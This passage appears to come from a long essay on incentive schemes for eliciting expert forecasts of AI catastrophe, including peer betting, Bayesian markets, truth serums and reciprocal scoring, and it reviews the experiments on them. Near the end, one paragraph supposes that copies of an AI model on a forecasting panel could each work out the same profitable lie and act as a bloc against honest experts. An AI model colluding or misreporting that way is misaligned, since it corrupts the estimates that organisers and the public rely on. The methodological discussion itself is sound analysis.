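The opposite arrangement, in which sceptics bet only on the answers of other sceptics and concerned experts only on those of other concerned experts, would help with differing priors. Members of each camp would need to share a prior only about their own camp. But members of the same camp are more likely to know one another, so separating the camps makes collusion easier.

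The two camps would also need different questions. With a threshold of 5%, all eleven sceptics in the 2023 project would have said no, and the organiser would have had to cancel their bets. With thresholds near each group's median, such as 0.1% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned, members of each group would be unsure how the others in it would answer. The organiser would learn more about the spread of opinion within each camp, but would still have to decide how to average across the two camps.

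Dividing experts into camps is awkward. If the organiser sorts them by their earlier forecasts, she has already asked them much of what she wants to know, without giving them an incentive to answer truthfully. She could sort them by profession instead, but the academics in Field's study averaged close to the middle of the scale, and many of them probably agree with the safety researchers.

Baillon's advice to choose questions that are new to respondents might also help. An organiser might ask whether an expert would put the risk at 5% or more if an evaluator found that AI systems could copy themselves and resist being shut down. Few people have seen survey results on that question. But one camp may already know a topic that is new to the other. About 70% of the academics in Field's survey knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, which safety researchers discuss routinely. A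 sceptic may also expect her colleagues to answer sceptically even if none of them has seen the question before.

Other mechanisms only partly avoid these problems. The bets that Baillon and Xu illustrate with films don't require a common prior, but they require a collection of similar items, and the proof doesn't rule out other equilibria in which people misreport. According to *Eliciting health beliefs*, versions of the Bayesian truth serum depend on common priors or well-behaved beliefs, and on large, well-mixed groups of respondents, a condition that AI experts who belong to camps don't meet.

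Many experts would tell the truth anyway. Baillon and colleagues cite evidence that people dislike lying about private information, and scientists may feel a particular duty to be honest about a danger to humanity. Whether this is enough depends on the stake. The expert who expects only 10% of her colleagues to agree with her would gain $40 by lying at a stake of $100, and $2,100 at $5,240. Baillon suggests giving the rewards to charity if payment might weaken people's own motivation, but the charity would also receive more if this expert lied. An organiser who relies on experts' honesty should therefore keep the stake small, but in the running example a stake of $100 pays for less than $4 worth of research.

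## What experiments show about paying for unverifiable answers

The theory predicts what experts would do if they understood the payments and expected one another to be honest. Real people may misread the rules, distrust each other or tell the truth without being paid. Several teams have tried the mechanisms on students and online workers, though not on AI experts. The important comparison is with simply asking people, which is what an organiser would otherwise do. Lehmann reviewed the experiments and considers the evidence too sparse and weak to recommend any of these mechanisms yet for science, policy or business.

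### Counting zeros for a better guess

The best evidence that peer betting makes people work harder comes from an online experiment that Baillon and colleagues ran in May 2020 with 210 American students. Each student saw ten pairs of boxes containing yellow and blue balls and had to guess which box in each pair a virtual coin toss had selected as the "actual" box. Students knew roughly what the boxes held. For instance, one pair had 120 yellow and 80 blue balls altogether, with more than half of the yellow ones in the left box. Before guessing, students could draw one ball from the actual box if they first counted the zeros in a grid of zeros and ones. A yellow ball suggested that the actual box was the left one, and a blue ball suggested the right.

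One group of students received a flat fee of £3.25. A second group also won 20p for each correct guess and lost 20p for each wrong one. The third group made peer bets with a £1 stake. For example, if the price of the left box was 60% and 82% of the others chose it, a student who chose it earned 22p. Baillon and colleagues set the amounts so that a correct guess would earn about 20p on average in both the second and third groups.

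Paying for accuracy raised the share of tasks on which students did the counting by 23 percentage points over the flat fee. Peer betting raised it by 16 points, or by 14 after adjusting for age, sex and other differences, which is nearly two-thirds of the effect of paying for accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for peer betting runs from 5 to 27 points, so the true effect could be modest. Still, students worked harder under peer betting even though their pay never depended on which box was right. They seem to have understood the payment rules, since only four of the 210 failed a quiz on them at the end.

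The experiment didn't test honesty, because students who drew a ball had hardly any reason to choose a box other than the one it pointed to. They usually chose that box under all three schemes, including the flat fee. The conditions were also close to ideal for peer betting. The contents of the boxes gave everyone the same expectation, so the bets were priced correctly. Nobody had an opinion beforehand, and a few moments of counting always produced a useful signal, whereas an expert who spends an afternoon reading about AI risk may find nothing that changes her answer.

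### Admitting to broken rules

The health survey by Baillon and colleagues was closer to real use, because nobody could check the answers. In October and November 2020, 692 students in the UK said whether eight statements about breaches of Covid-19 guidance were true of them, such as having stood less than two metres from the next person in a queue during the past week. A student might not bother to remember such an incident, or might prefer not to admit it. One group received a flat fee, and another made peer bets at a price set by the previous week's answers. A third group received a flat fee but saw the same figures as the peer bettors, to test whether the figures alone changed people's answers.

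Peer bettors admitted to about 10 percentage points more breaches than the ordinary flat-fee group in the first week of betting, and to 8 or 9 points more in the second. Seeing the figures without betting raised admissions by about 5 points in the first week and made no difference in the second. The 5-point rise could be chance, or seeing the figures could explain part of the peer bettors' increase that week.

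Statements that said "at least twice" instead of "at least once" showed no effect. Baillon and colleagues suggest that people find a repeated breach harder to excuse, so embarrassment outweighed the small reward. That may be right, but they focused their analysis on the "at least once" statements after seeing that only those showed a possible difference, which makes it more likely that the difference arose by chance.

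More admissions also don't necessarily mean more honesty. The first week's price came from a survey that paid a flat fee. A student who expected betting to make her peers more candid should have expected admissions to exceed that price. She would then have profited by admitting to everything, regardless of what she had done. This is less of a concern in the second week, when the price came from the previous week's peer bettors and the effect was almost as large. Greater honesty remains the most likely explanation, but these results can't confirm it.

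It is also unclear whether peer betting made the students think harder. In the first week, peer bettors spent about 2.6 seconds longer on each statement than the flat-fee group, which spent six or seven seconds. In the second week, the difference was about one second and could have been due to chance.

### When other people might lie

A Bayesian market works on nearly the same principle as peer betting, but Lehmann reports that in a separate study by Baillon, Tereick and Wang, it made answers no more truthful than simply asking did. He thinks the contrast with peer betting needs more research. One possible reason for it is that a Bayesian market rewards honesty much less than peer betting does for the same stake.

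Another possible reason is that people don't trust each other to be honest. Xu's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Eliciting Preferences and Private Information*, tested this with 87 participants in a Rotterdam laboratory. They traded in markets of eight for 14 rounds. In each round, every trader privately drew a red or blue ball and reported a colour. Those who reported red could buy an asset worth half a euro for each of the other traders who reported red, and those who reported blue could sell it. Xu filled some places with computer programs that always reported the true colour, and participants could see how many of the other traders were human.

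| Other traders in the market | Truthful reports | Truthful after a red ball | Truthful after a blue ball | Reported red | Drew red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven programs | 80% | 85% | 77% | 45% | 36% |
| Five programs and two people | 68% | 81% | 60% | 55% | 36% |
| Seven people | 63% | 85% | 51% | 63% | 37% |

People were less truthful in markets with more human traders. Most of the false reports came from people who had drawn blue and claimed red. When all eight traders were human, those who drew blue told the truth about half the time. An organiser who trusted the answers would have concluded that 63% of the traders had drawn red, when 37% had.

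Xu's explanation is that people are more used to buying than to selling something they don't own. Once a few traders bought against their signals, the asset rose in value, which encouraged others to ignore their signals too. In the all-human markets, truthful trading was the most profitable strategy in a round only 69% of the time, compared with 96% or more in the markets with programs. However, there were only four all-human markets, and most of the inflated prices came from one of them.

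Truthful reports rose from 57% to about 80% over the 14 rounds in the mixed markets, but the all-human markets showed no such improvement. A panel of AI experts would also be all human, and might answer each question only once. Peer betting may avoid part of the problem, since the students in the health survey only had to choose between "true" and "false", without thinking about selling an asset.

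Xu had no flat-fee group, so the experiment can't show whether simply asking people would have worked better. Gao and colleagues (2014) made that comparison for a different mechanism, called peer prediction. The organiser uses each respondent's answer to calculate the probability that another respondent will give a particular answer, and pays the first respondent according to how accurate that probability is. Lehmann reports that Gao and colleagues hired online workers to play a simple version repeatedly and showed them what every combination of answers would pay. The workers quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more than the truth. A control group paid a flat fee was more truthful.

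Lehmann points out that the design favoured simply asking people. The workers had many rounds to learn how to cheat, and telling the truth took no effort, so an incentive couldn't improve answers by encouraging more work. The game could also reward a whole group for giving the same answer. A Bayesian market and peer betting never do this, so AI experts couldn't cheat in exactly the same way. The finding that many people will tell the truth for a flat fee, and that a payment scheme can give them a reason to stop, still applies.

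### Telling respondents that honesty pays

Researchers have used the Bayesian truth serum in many more experiments, but most of them didn't really test it. The serum also asks each respondent to predict the others' answers. It pays her more if her prediction is accurate and if her own answer is more common than the group predicted. Suppose a panel predicts 30% yes answers and 36% say yes. Each yes scores ln(0.36/0.30), or about 0.18, and each no scores ln(0.64/0.70), or about −0.09. As in a Bayesian market, an expert who believes the answer is yes expects more yes answers than her colleagues do on average, so she expects the group to underestimate how common her answer is.

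Few survey respondents would follow an explanation of the Bayesian truth serum. Prelec, who invented the serum, suggested leaving the explanation out and assuring people that they will earn most by being truthful. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and argues that experiments using it show only what happens when people believe the assurance.

Paying for unverifiable answers often works. Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names they recognised, included some invented ones, and in some experiments paid a little for every name a person claimed to know. The assurance almost eliminated the extra false claims that these payments prompted. In another experiment, people simply asked how much of their earnings they would donate said 77%, and those given the assurance said 47%. People who actually had to give up the money donated 44%.

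Other results are weaker. Barrage and Lee (2010) had students vote on whether to donate to a public good. 40% voted for a real donation, 81% for a hypothetical one, and 66% for a hypothetical one with the assurance. The assurance affected only women and inexperienced respondents, and Lehmann infers that it may not work well on a panel of experienced men. Schoenegger (2023) found that the assurance changed the answers to four of seven philosophical questions, but a follow-up study with different questions found no effect.

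One experiment by Weaver and Prelec tested the serum itself by leaving out the assurance and showing people their scores after each question. People claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on. This kind of feedback would be hard to give to a panel that answers only a handful of questions about AI catastrophe.

The closest precedent for using the assurance on experts is John, Loewenstein and Prelec's (2012) survey of questionable research practices among about 2,000 psychologists. They promised that the scoring rewarded truthful answers, gave a link to Prelec's paper, and made the payments to charity. Slightly more of those given the assurance admitted to such practices than in a control group. So the assurance can influence researchers who are free to look it up, although most of these psychologists probably didn't.

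Honesty earns the most on average only if everyone else is honest and the assumptions about people's expectations hold, which an organiser can't guarantee. In a survey of energy experts by Zhou and colleagues (2019), those who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25% or by more than 50% would have earned a high score, while those who predicted something in between would have lost points. Promising this last group that honesty would earn the most would have misled them.

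Lehmann warns that respondents who discover this may stop trusting researchers' instructions. The risk is greater with AI experts, because many of them could work through the proof, and on a panel that meets repeatedly, because one member could tell the rest. An organiser could instead truthfully say that honesty pays best *if* the other experts are honest and share the same expectations. But this would probably be less persuasive, especially to an expert who already thinks her colleagues see things differently.

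### Why full explanations can backfire

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the obvious alternative, which is to show people exactly how their answers affect their pay. They found that this can make answers worse even under a proper scoring rule, where the outcome is known and nobody has to guess what others will say. The rule they studied pays in chances of winning a fixed prize, so that a respondent's attitude to risk shouldn't matter. They told students the probability that a computer would select a red urn, say 20%, and then asked for that probability back. They told all the students that an accurate answer would give them the best chance of winning the $8 prize.

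| What students learned about the payments | False reports |
|---|---|
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance of winning | 21.7% |
| The same, with a description of the rule in words | 24.5% |
| The chances of winning for every possible answer | 41.5% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% |

When students could see the numbers, they tended to shift their answers towards 50%. Suppose the true probability of red is 80%. A student who reports 70% lowers her chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. This reduces her overall chance from 84% to 83%, even though it looks like a good trade.

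The same temptation would be serious for small probabilities. Someone who believes the risk of catastrophe is 1% but reports 11% would lower her overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, but her chance of winning if the catastrophe happened would rise from 2% to 21%. If money kept its value after a catastrophe, full explanations could therefore push estimates of AI risk upwards.

Distortions of this kind can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition and asked students how likely they were to have come first in a group of four. Without the numbers, men put their chances 15 percentage points higher than equally able women did. The gap was only 4 points when students had the numbers, and could have been due to chance.

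Peer betting offers no middle answer to drift towards, so this bias can't appear in it. In the box experiment, Baillon and colleagues explained the payments in full, without hinting that honesty was best, and students still followed their draws. But Lehmann reports that peer bettors in the health survey said they understood less than the flat-fee group did. He argues that people respond to what they think a mechanism rewards, rather than to what it actually rewards. He suggests giving two groups different but equally correct explanations to see whether they behave the same way.

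For a panel of AI experts, describing the payment rule in words and providing the full rule on request seems a reasonable compromise. In the experiment by Danz and colleagues, a description in words produced almost as few false reports as saying nothing about the rule. The 60 students who had seen neither the numbers nor the description could ask for the details, and only one did, though AI researchers would probably be more curious.

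### Experts who might try hard anyway

Payment can also weaken people's own motives for doing a task well, an effect economists call crowding out. Lehmann raises this as a risk for experts, who may want to answer accurately out of interest or professional pride. A bet on colleagues' opinions could make a question about human survival feel like a game. None of these experiments measured crowding out among experts, so the size of the risk is unknown.

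There is better evidence that simply asking people for their probabilities is hard to improve on. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, studied people who traded on geopolitical events in a prediction market and had to state their own probability before each trade. When combined statistically, these stated probabilities were at least as accurate as the market's prices. However, because the participants were about to trade on the events, they already had a reason to inform themselves. The result suggests that people will share what they know when asked, but not that they would have learned as much without the market.

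Most participants in the other experiments knew little about what they were asked. Lehmann notes at least six times in his review that respondents did barely better than guessing. When Mandal and colleagues (2020) tried to evaluate peer prediction for long-term forecasting, online workers did worse than guessing under every payment scheme. No incentive can bring out knowledge that people don't have, and although experts have more to reveal, the encouraging results so far come from students and online workers. According to Lehmann, a related mechanism slightly improved the grades that students gave one another's work in a real class, and online workers made more accurate forecasts under reciprocal scoring than when they were simply asked.

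But there is also less room to increase experts' effort. If 90% of a panel would study the evidence for a flat fee, no payment scheme can raise that share by 16 percentage points, as peer betting did with the boxes. In the 2023 project on disagreement about AI risk, the median sceptic put in 80 hours, so lack of effort was hardly the main problem. Students counted zeros for an expected gain of pennies, so they had little to gain by lying. A stake large enough to pay for an expert's afternoon could also tempt her to lie if she expects her colleagues to disagree with her.

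A randomised trial could settle much of this. An organiser could give AI experts questions that will have answers within months, such as how a new model will score on a safety test, and pay half of them a flat fee and the other half by peer betting. She could compare how much evidence each group read and how accurate its answers were. If 70% of the flat-fee group read the evidence and peer betting raised that to 85%, she would need about 120 experts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An effect half as large would require more than 500 in each. Field's survey of AI experts had only 111 respondents, fewer than the smaller trial would need in each group.

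## From yes-or-no answers to a probability, and the problem of expert fatigue

An organiser can't work out the experts' probabilities from the endorsement rate at a single threshold, so she has to ask about other thresholds too. Lehmann imagines 100 questions, each asking whether the probability of a major crisis caused by AI this century is at least x%. He calls this "extremely cumbersome, impractical, and tiring".

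Answering 100 threshold questions might be bearable for a single event. In the health survey by Baillon and colleagues, peer bettors spent about nine seconds on each statement, so 100 questions would take 15 minutes. But organisers usually want more than one probability. LEAP asked for the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100 in two scenarios. Eliciting those six probabilities this way would take 600 questions and an hour and a half, even for an expert who has already decided what she believes.

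Evenly spaced thresholds are also in the wrong places. An expert who puts the risk at 0.01% and one who puts it at 0.9% would both answer no to all 100 questions, although their estimates differ by a factor of 90. And 80 of the questions would be about probabilities above 20%, which only a minority of experts give.

Neither mechanism can elicit a probability directly. Baillon points out that a market has only buyers and sellers, so it can't handle a question with more than two answers. The Bayesian truth serum can, but if an organiser offered eight ranges of probability, each expert would also have to predict what share of the panel would choose each range. Paying experts only when their numbers match is no better, because two who answered 8% and 9% would earn nothing despite almost agreeing.

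### Ladders and halving

Seven possible thresholds are 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%. Each is about three times the one below, so the scale is roughly logarithmic. The answers sort experts into eight ranges, but they don't distinguish an estimate of 4% from one of 9%.

Successive halving reaches the same eight ranges in three questions. The organiser asks about 1% first, then about 10% if the expert said yes or 0.1% if she said no, and then about the one threshold left in the range her answers allow. The organiser can also halve the ordinary percentage scale, starting at 50%. Someone who believes 5% would say no at 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%, yes at 3.1% and 4.7%, and no at 5.5%. Seven such questions divide the scale into 128 steps of about 0.8 percentage points, which is still too coarse to separate 0.01% from 0.7%.

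| Method | Questions per probability | Minutes for six probabilities | What the answers distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 even thresholds | 100 | 90 | steps of one point, nothing below 1% |
| Seven-step ladder | 7 | 6 | factors of about three |
| Halving the ladder | 3 | 3 | factors of about three |
| Halving the percentage scale | 7 | 6 | steps of 0.8 points |
| One threshold per group | 1 | 1 | shares of the panel, not individual estimates |

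Halving also has a flaw, because an expert's first answer decides which bet she gets next. Suppose the organiser starts at 5%, with a price of 30% and a stake of $100, and then asks those who said yes about 20%. An expert who believes 4% expects to win $2.73 by honestly saying no, and perhaps another $3 on the next question down. If she says yes, she expects to lose $2.73 but gets to bet on the 20% question. If the price for that question is 40% and she expects only 28% of the group to say yes, she expects to win $12 by answering no. In total, she expects $9.27 from lying and $5.73 from telling the truth. If she lies, the organiser records her estimate as between 5% and 20%.

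### Why bets on one question interfere

Baillon warns that running several markets on the same question can create dependencies that change a respondent's best strategy, as in the halving example. A ladder on which everyone answers every question avoids this problem, but its seven bets tend to win or lose together because they all depend on the same panel. If the panel turns out to be more worried than expected, yes answers do well at every threshold.

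An expert who puts the risk at 2% says yes to the four lowest thresholds and no to the three highest, so her gains and losses partly cancel. An expert who puts it at 50% says yes to all seven, so hers don't cancel in this way. If she dislikes risk, she can make her pay steadier by saying no at 10% and 30%, which makes her look less worried than she is. An expert with a very low estimate has a similar incentive in the opposite direction, so risk aversion pushes the reported estimates towards the middle.

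The organiser can deal with both problems by drawing one threshold at random before the session, sealing it in an envelope and paying only for the answer at that threshold. An expert then can't use her earlier answers to get a better bet, and she has no other bets to balance. If the organiser uses halving, he can infer each expert's answer at the sealed threshold from the answers she gave, so the whole panel still bets on the same question.

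This also suggests a much quicker format, in which an expert on AI could type "4%" and let software answer yes at every threshold up to 4% and no at every higher one. The same shortcut works for the "multiple price list", which economists often use when they can check the outcome, though the list itself is no use for extinction. In an example from *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox* (Healy), each row offers a choice between $10 if the event happens and $10 with a stated probability, which rises from 0% to 100% down the list. Someone who believes the event has a 5% chance prefers the bet on the event until the stated probability passes 5%, and the lottery after that, so one number determines the choice in every row.

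The expert would then type six numbers instead of giving 600 answers, so the tedium that worries Lehmann can be avoided. But she would no longer see the bet she is making, and a number that commits her to a hundred possible bets on her colleagues is much harder to understand than a single yes-or-no answer.

The sealed envelope also doesn't help if the organiser gets a price wrong. Suppose there are only two thresholds, 1% and 5%, with peer-betting prices of 80% and 30%. An expert who believes 6% expects 70% of the panel to say yes at 1%, and 36.4% at 5%. If she says yes to both, on a $100 stake she expects to lose $10 if the organiser draws the first threshold and gain $6.36 if it is the second. If she says no to both, she expects to gain $10 or lose $6.36, which is better on average. She can't say no at 1% and yes at 5% without contradicting herself. The bad price at 1% therefore gives her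 a reason to answer dishonestly at 5% too, where the price was right.

A ladder also needs thresholds far from the middle of opinion, where peer betting works worst. With the same uncertainty as in the running example, it takes a stake of $4,400 to make $200 of research worthwhile at a threshold where the experts expect half the panel to say yes. Where they expect 10% of the panel to say yes, it takes $12,200, and more after allowing for the chance that nobody says yes and the organiser cancels the bets.

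In the model by Frongillo and colleagues, honesty is an equilibrium only at the median. At most one step of a ladder can be at the median, so honesty is not an equilibrium at the other steps. The table extends their example to five thresholds, assuming that each price equals the honest endorsement rate and that everyone else answers honestly.

| Experts who should say yes | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
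|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who do best by saying yes | 63% | 56% | 50% | 44% | 37% |

If experts gave the answers that paid them most, an organiser would conclude that 37% of them put the risk above the highest threshold and 37% put it below the lowest, when the true figure is 10% in each case. A panel with mostly moderate views would look deeply divided. Many experts would resist the temptation to misreport, but far more of them would face it with the ladder than with a single question at the median.

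### One threshold per group

For a question with more than two answers, Baillon proposes dividing the respondents into groups and giving each group a single yes-or-no question. One group might be asked whether the probability of AI catastrophe is above 1%, another whether it is above 5%, and another whether it is above 20%. Each expert makes one bet, so a bad price in one group can't affect the others. The organiser learns roughly what share of experts is above each threshold, but combining the answers into one estimate is a separate step.

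Baillon says that this needs a sufficiently large sample. With 100 experts and five thresholds, each group has 20 members. If the true endorsement rate is about half, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points, compared with 5 points if all 100 answered the same question. Suppose 50% of experts put the risk at 5% or more, and 40% put it at 10% or more. With groups of 20, the higher threshold would get more yes answers than the lower one about one time in five, which makes no sense as a description of anyone's beliefs. Even if the organiser cares only about these 100 people, and not about the wider field, the error is still about 10 points.

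At the outer thresholds, everyone in a group may give the same answer. If 5% of experts would say yes, a group of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them, and then nobody gets paid. Reducing the standard error to 5 percentage points at every threshold would take 500 experts.

Dividing respondents is more practical for a large survey that pays no bets. Of the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 answered the general question about extinction or disempowerment. For a panel of about 100, it seems better to have everyone give one number and to pay at a sealed threshold, provided the experts understand the bet, because this keeps the whole sample at every threshold. Dividing the panel is better if the organiser doubts her prices or doubts that her experts will have patience for the explanation, and she doesn't need to know what any individual believes.

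### Who gets tired and leaves

*Improving Low-Probability Judgments* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of asking about unlikely events. Lehmann reports that lists of yes-or-no choices took respondents twice as long as other formats, such as typing a number into a box, and that significantly fewer of the people given the lists stayed for the whole survey period.

But most of an expert's time goes into deciding what she believes, and no answer format removes that work. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. His teammates' comments often arrived more than a week later, when he had forgotten his reasoning and had to rely on his notes. His team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and he gradually lost motivation. Another participant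 found the tournament "a drag at points" but carried on because he had made a commitment, believed in forecasting and would earn money both for accuracy and for staying.

A reader in the same discussion put the drop-out rates at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Karger and colleagues had predicted that some of the tasks they recommend, such as breaking a risk into a tree of conditional questions, would "severely tax the patience" of forecasting teams.

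Many more experts never take part. About 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 responded, as did about 10% of those Field invited. One-off surveys lose most people at the invitation, and panels lose more between rounds.

Drop-out biases the results if worried and unworried experts leave at different rates. Losing half the panel at random would only make the results noisier. Suppose 30 of 100 experts put the risk at 5% or more, and 30% of them drop out, along with 60% of the others. The panel loses 51 people, the same proportion of experts as the XPT lost. Of the 49 who remain, 21 say yes, so the endorsement rate rises from 30% to 43% even though nobody has changed their mind. Depending on which 51 people left, the rate among those remaining could be anything from 0% to 61%. With 19% drop-out, it could only be between 14% and 37%.

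In peer betting, the price also becomes too low when the worried experts stay and others drop out. If the organiser still announces 30% and the remaining experts realise who has stayed, almost all of them will expect to profit by saying yes.

The reader who gave the drop-out figures suggested that the bias runs this way. Superforecasters are used to spending long hours on tournaments, but this is unusual for academics. The experts who join and stay may therefore be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including that AI could destroy humanity. The reader proposed giving participants a personality test and recruiting academics from unrelated fields for comparison. This is speculation, but part of it fits the 2023 project by Rosenberg and colleagues, where the sceptics, nearly all of them superforecasters, put in far more hours than the concerned group. Sceptics who aren't used to such long hours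 might be the first to leave, since they are likely to think the exercise is a waste of time.

An organiser can test for this cheaply by asking everyone for one rough probability on the first day, for a flat fee, and later comparing the answers of people who left with those of people who stayed. For people who ignore the invitation, the nearest substitute is to compare prompt respondents with those who reply only after several reminders. The XPT participant who lost motivation also thought he would have stayed more engaged if teams had three to five people and experts could stick to questions in their own field.

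### Percentages, odds and coin tosses

In the public survey that accompanied the XPT, the median estimate of extinction risk was 750,000 times higher when people answered in percentages than when they answered in odds. If answering in odds lowered the AI experts' estimates only tenfold, their median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 would fall from 12% to 1.2%, below the superforecasters' 2.13%.

Readers of the announcement disagreed about the cause. One argued that people mostly see percentages between 5 and 95, as in election forecasts, and see odds in connection with lotteries. To him, a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low, but the same chance sounds high when written as 1 in 1,000. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might therefore give very different numbers in the two formats. Another reader blamed the sample probabilities printed beside the question, because the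 odds version included many very small ones. He proposed swapping them, so that the percentages came with rare events such as death by lightning and the odds with common ones such as the roll of a die.

Threshold questions have this problem too. The same expert might say yes to "at least 0.1%" and no to "at least 1 in 1,000". The choice of thresholds is also a hint, since a ladder that stops at 30% suggests that higher answers are eccentric. Splitting the panel so that each group sees only one threshold doesn't remove the hint, because experts may still take that threshold as a sign of what the organiser considers reasonable. Two sensible precautions are to print the percentage and the ratio together, as in "1% (1 in 100)", and to give half the panel a ladder with a different range.

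People's estimates of small probabilities are unstable in any format. Karger and colleagues cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people give too much weight to a tiny probability when a question draws attention to it, and otherwise tend to ignore it. One remedy Karger and colleagues offer is to fix the probability and let forecasters choose the quantity. An organiser might ask an expert for the number of deaths from AI this century that she thinks has a 1% chance of being exceeded, and then ask the same for 0.1%. If she answers 200 million and 2 billion, her probability that AI kills at least 800 million people is between 0.1% and 1%. She never has to assign a probability to a remote event, but the organiser would have to convert her answers back into yes or no before she could bet on them.

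Conditional trees let experts work with probabilities in a more familiar range. If a catastrophe needs five steps, and an expert gives each a 60% chance given the ones before, the overall probability is 7.8%. At 40% per step, it is 1%. Differences that seem modest at each step multiply into a large difference in the result. Each step also adds more questions to a list that is already too long.

A response to the Forecasting Research Institute's research plans on this problem, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, recommends comparative judgments. These suit Bayesian markets and peer betting well because they are already yes-or-no questions. An organiser could ask whether an AI catastrophe by 2100 is at least as likely as a fair coin landing heads five times in a row, which is about 3%. Seven heads in a row is 0.8%, and ten is 0.1%. Each extra toss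 halves the probability, so the coin gives experts a logarithmic scale they can picture. No one has tested whether it produces more stable answers than percentages.

### Forecasters that do not tire

An AI system can answer 600 threshold questions in minutes and won't drop out. On questions about the near future, the best systems now forecast about as well as skilled people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 their lead had been 20 points. These results are weak evidence about forecasts for 2100, but human forecasters have no track record that far ahead either.

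Answer formats can also distort language models' estimates. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that, on a 100-point scale, an irrelevant high number in a problem raised the estimates of one small model, GPT-4o mini, by 3.3 percentage points compared with an irrelevant low one. On a 13-point scale, the difference was 0.9 points. The study ran only four trials per condition, and stronger models may do better. But a three-point error would be large relative to most estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe.

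Lists of options cause larger distortions. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) describes a test in which several models saw the same correct answer five times in one list. On average, the models gave their most favoured copy 17 to 79 percentage points more probability than their least favoured. If a model had to spread its belief over eight ranges of risk, the result might depend heavily on how the organiser laid them out. Separate yes-or-no questions stop the options from competing with one another, but the models' probabilities for those weren't always well calibrated.

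It is also unclear what paying a model would mean, since a model has no living expenses. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which examines how to validate the beliefs that models report, includes a prompt telling the model that its estimates of a patient's condition will be scored with the Brier rule. Researchers who know the diagnosis can calculate that score. They don't know whether an AI catastrophe will happen, so they could only offer a score based on other respondents' answers.

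The bigger difficulty is that a hundred copies of a model aren't a hundred experts. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, averaging n of them is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For the 241 models in Kauk's study, a correlation of 0.5 would leave the equivalent of two independent forecasters, and even a correlation of 0.1 would leave fewer than ten. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so a low correlation seems unlikely.

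Identical copies that always gave the same answer would leave a Bayesian market with no trades and peer betting with no payments. If their answers varied because of randomness in how they generate text, a copy that said yes would have no evidence about AI that the others lacked. On a mixed panel, copies could also act as a bloc without communicating. If thirty copies each worked out the same profitable lie, they would take money from the honest experts just as thirty colluding humans would.

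An organiser could give the copies separate signals by handing each one different documents. The copies would share a common prior, which human experts in rival camps do not, so in that respect they would make an ideal panel. But an organiser who already has all the documents doesn't need a market, because she can give them all to a single model and use its answer.

AI may be more useful for reducing the work that tires human experts. The XPT participant who spent 90 minutes on one forecast thought that GPT-4, released a few months after the tournament, would have made it much quicker to read up on unfamiliar subjects. Current models could also summarise teammates' hasty notes and flag contradictions between an expert's answers at two thresholds. But if the whole panel relies on the same model for its reading, the experts' signals will be less independent, and their agreement will be weaker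 evidence.

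## Substitutes for the missing outcome

Some methods avoid thresholds by letting an expert state her probability directly. They then score it against an observable substitute for the outcome, such as other forecasters' estimates, the closing price of a market or an event in the near future.

These methods differ most in how they treat knowledge that few people have. Suppose an employee of an AI company sees the result of an unpublished safety test, and it leads her to raise her probability that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 from 3% to 10%. A government would particularly want to hear from her, but some of these methods would pay her more if she didn't reveal what she knows.

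### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed the method that the XPT later used for its long-range questions. It has four steps.

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into two teams that can't see each other's work.
2. The members of each team share evidence and arguments with one another.
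3. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other team.
4. The organiser works out both medians and pays each forecaster more the closer she came.

Everyone can collect their money within days, even for a forecast about 2100. Lehmann describes a related method, proxy scoring, that needs no teams. Each forecaster states a probability, and the organiser scores it with a proper scoring rule, using the average of all the forecasts in place of the outcome. A forecaster does best by reporting what she believes if she thinks the average is a better estimate than her own and has no reason to expect it to be higher or lower than hers.

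Neither method rewards the truth directly. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that forecasters might still converge on it, because the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose if they all expect each other to aim for accuracy. Sempere (2022), in *Better scoring rules*, is less convinced. He compares reciprocal scoring to the economist John Maynard Keynes's imaginary beauty contest, in which newspaper readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose.

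Karger and colleagues accept that forecasters could agree on a lazy answer. In their example, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing only her own answer. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the work, the other two have to do it as well to win. This is one reason to recruit people with a reputation for taking forecasting seriously.

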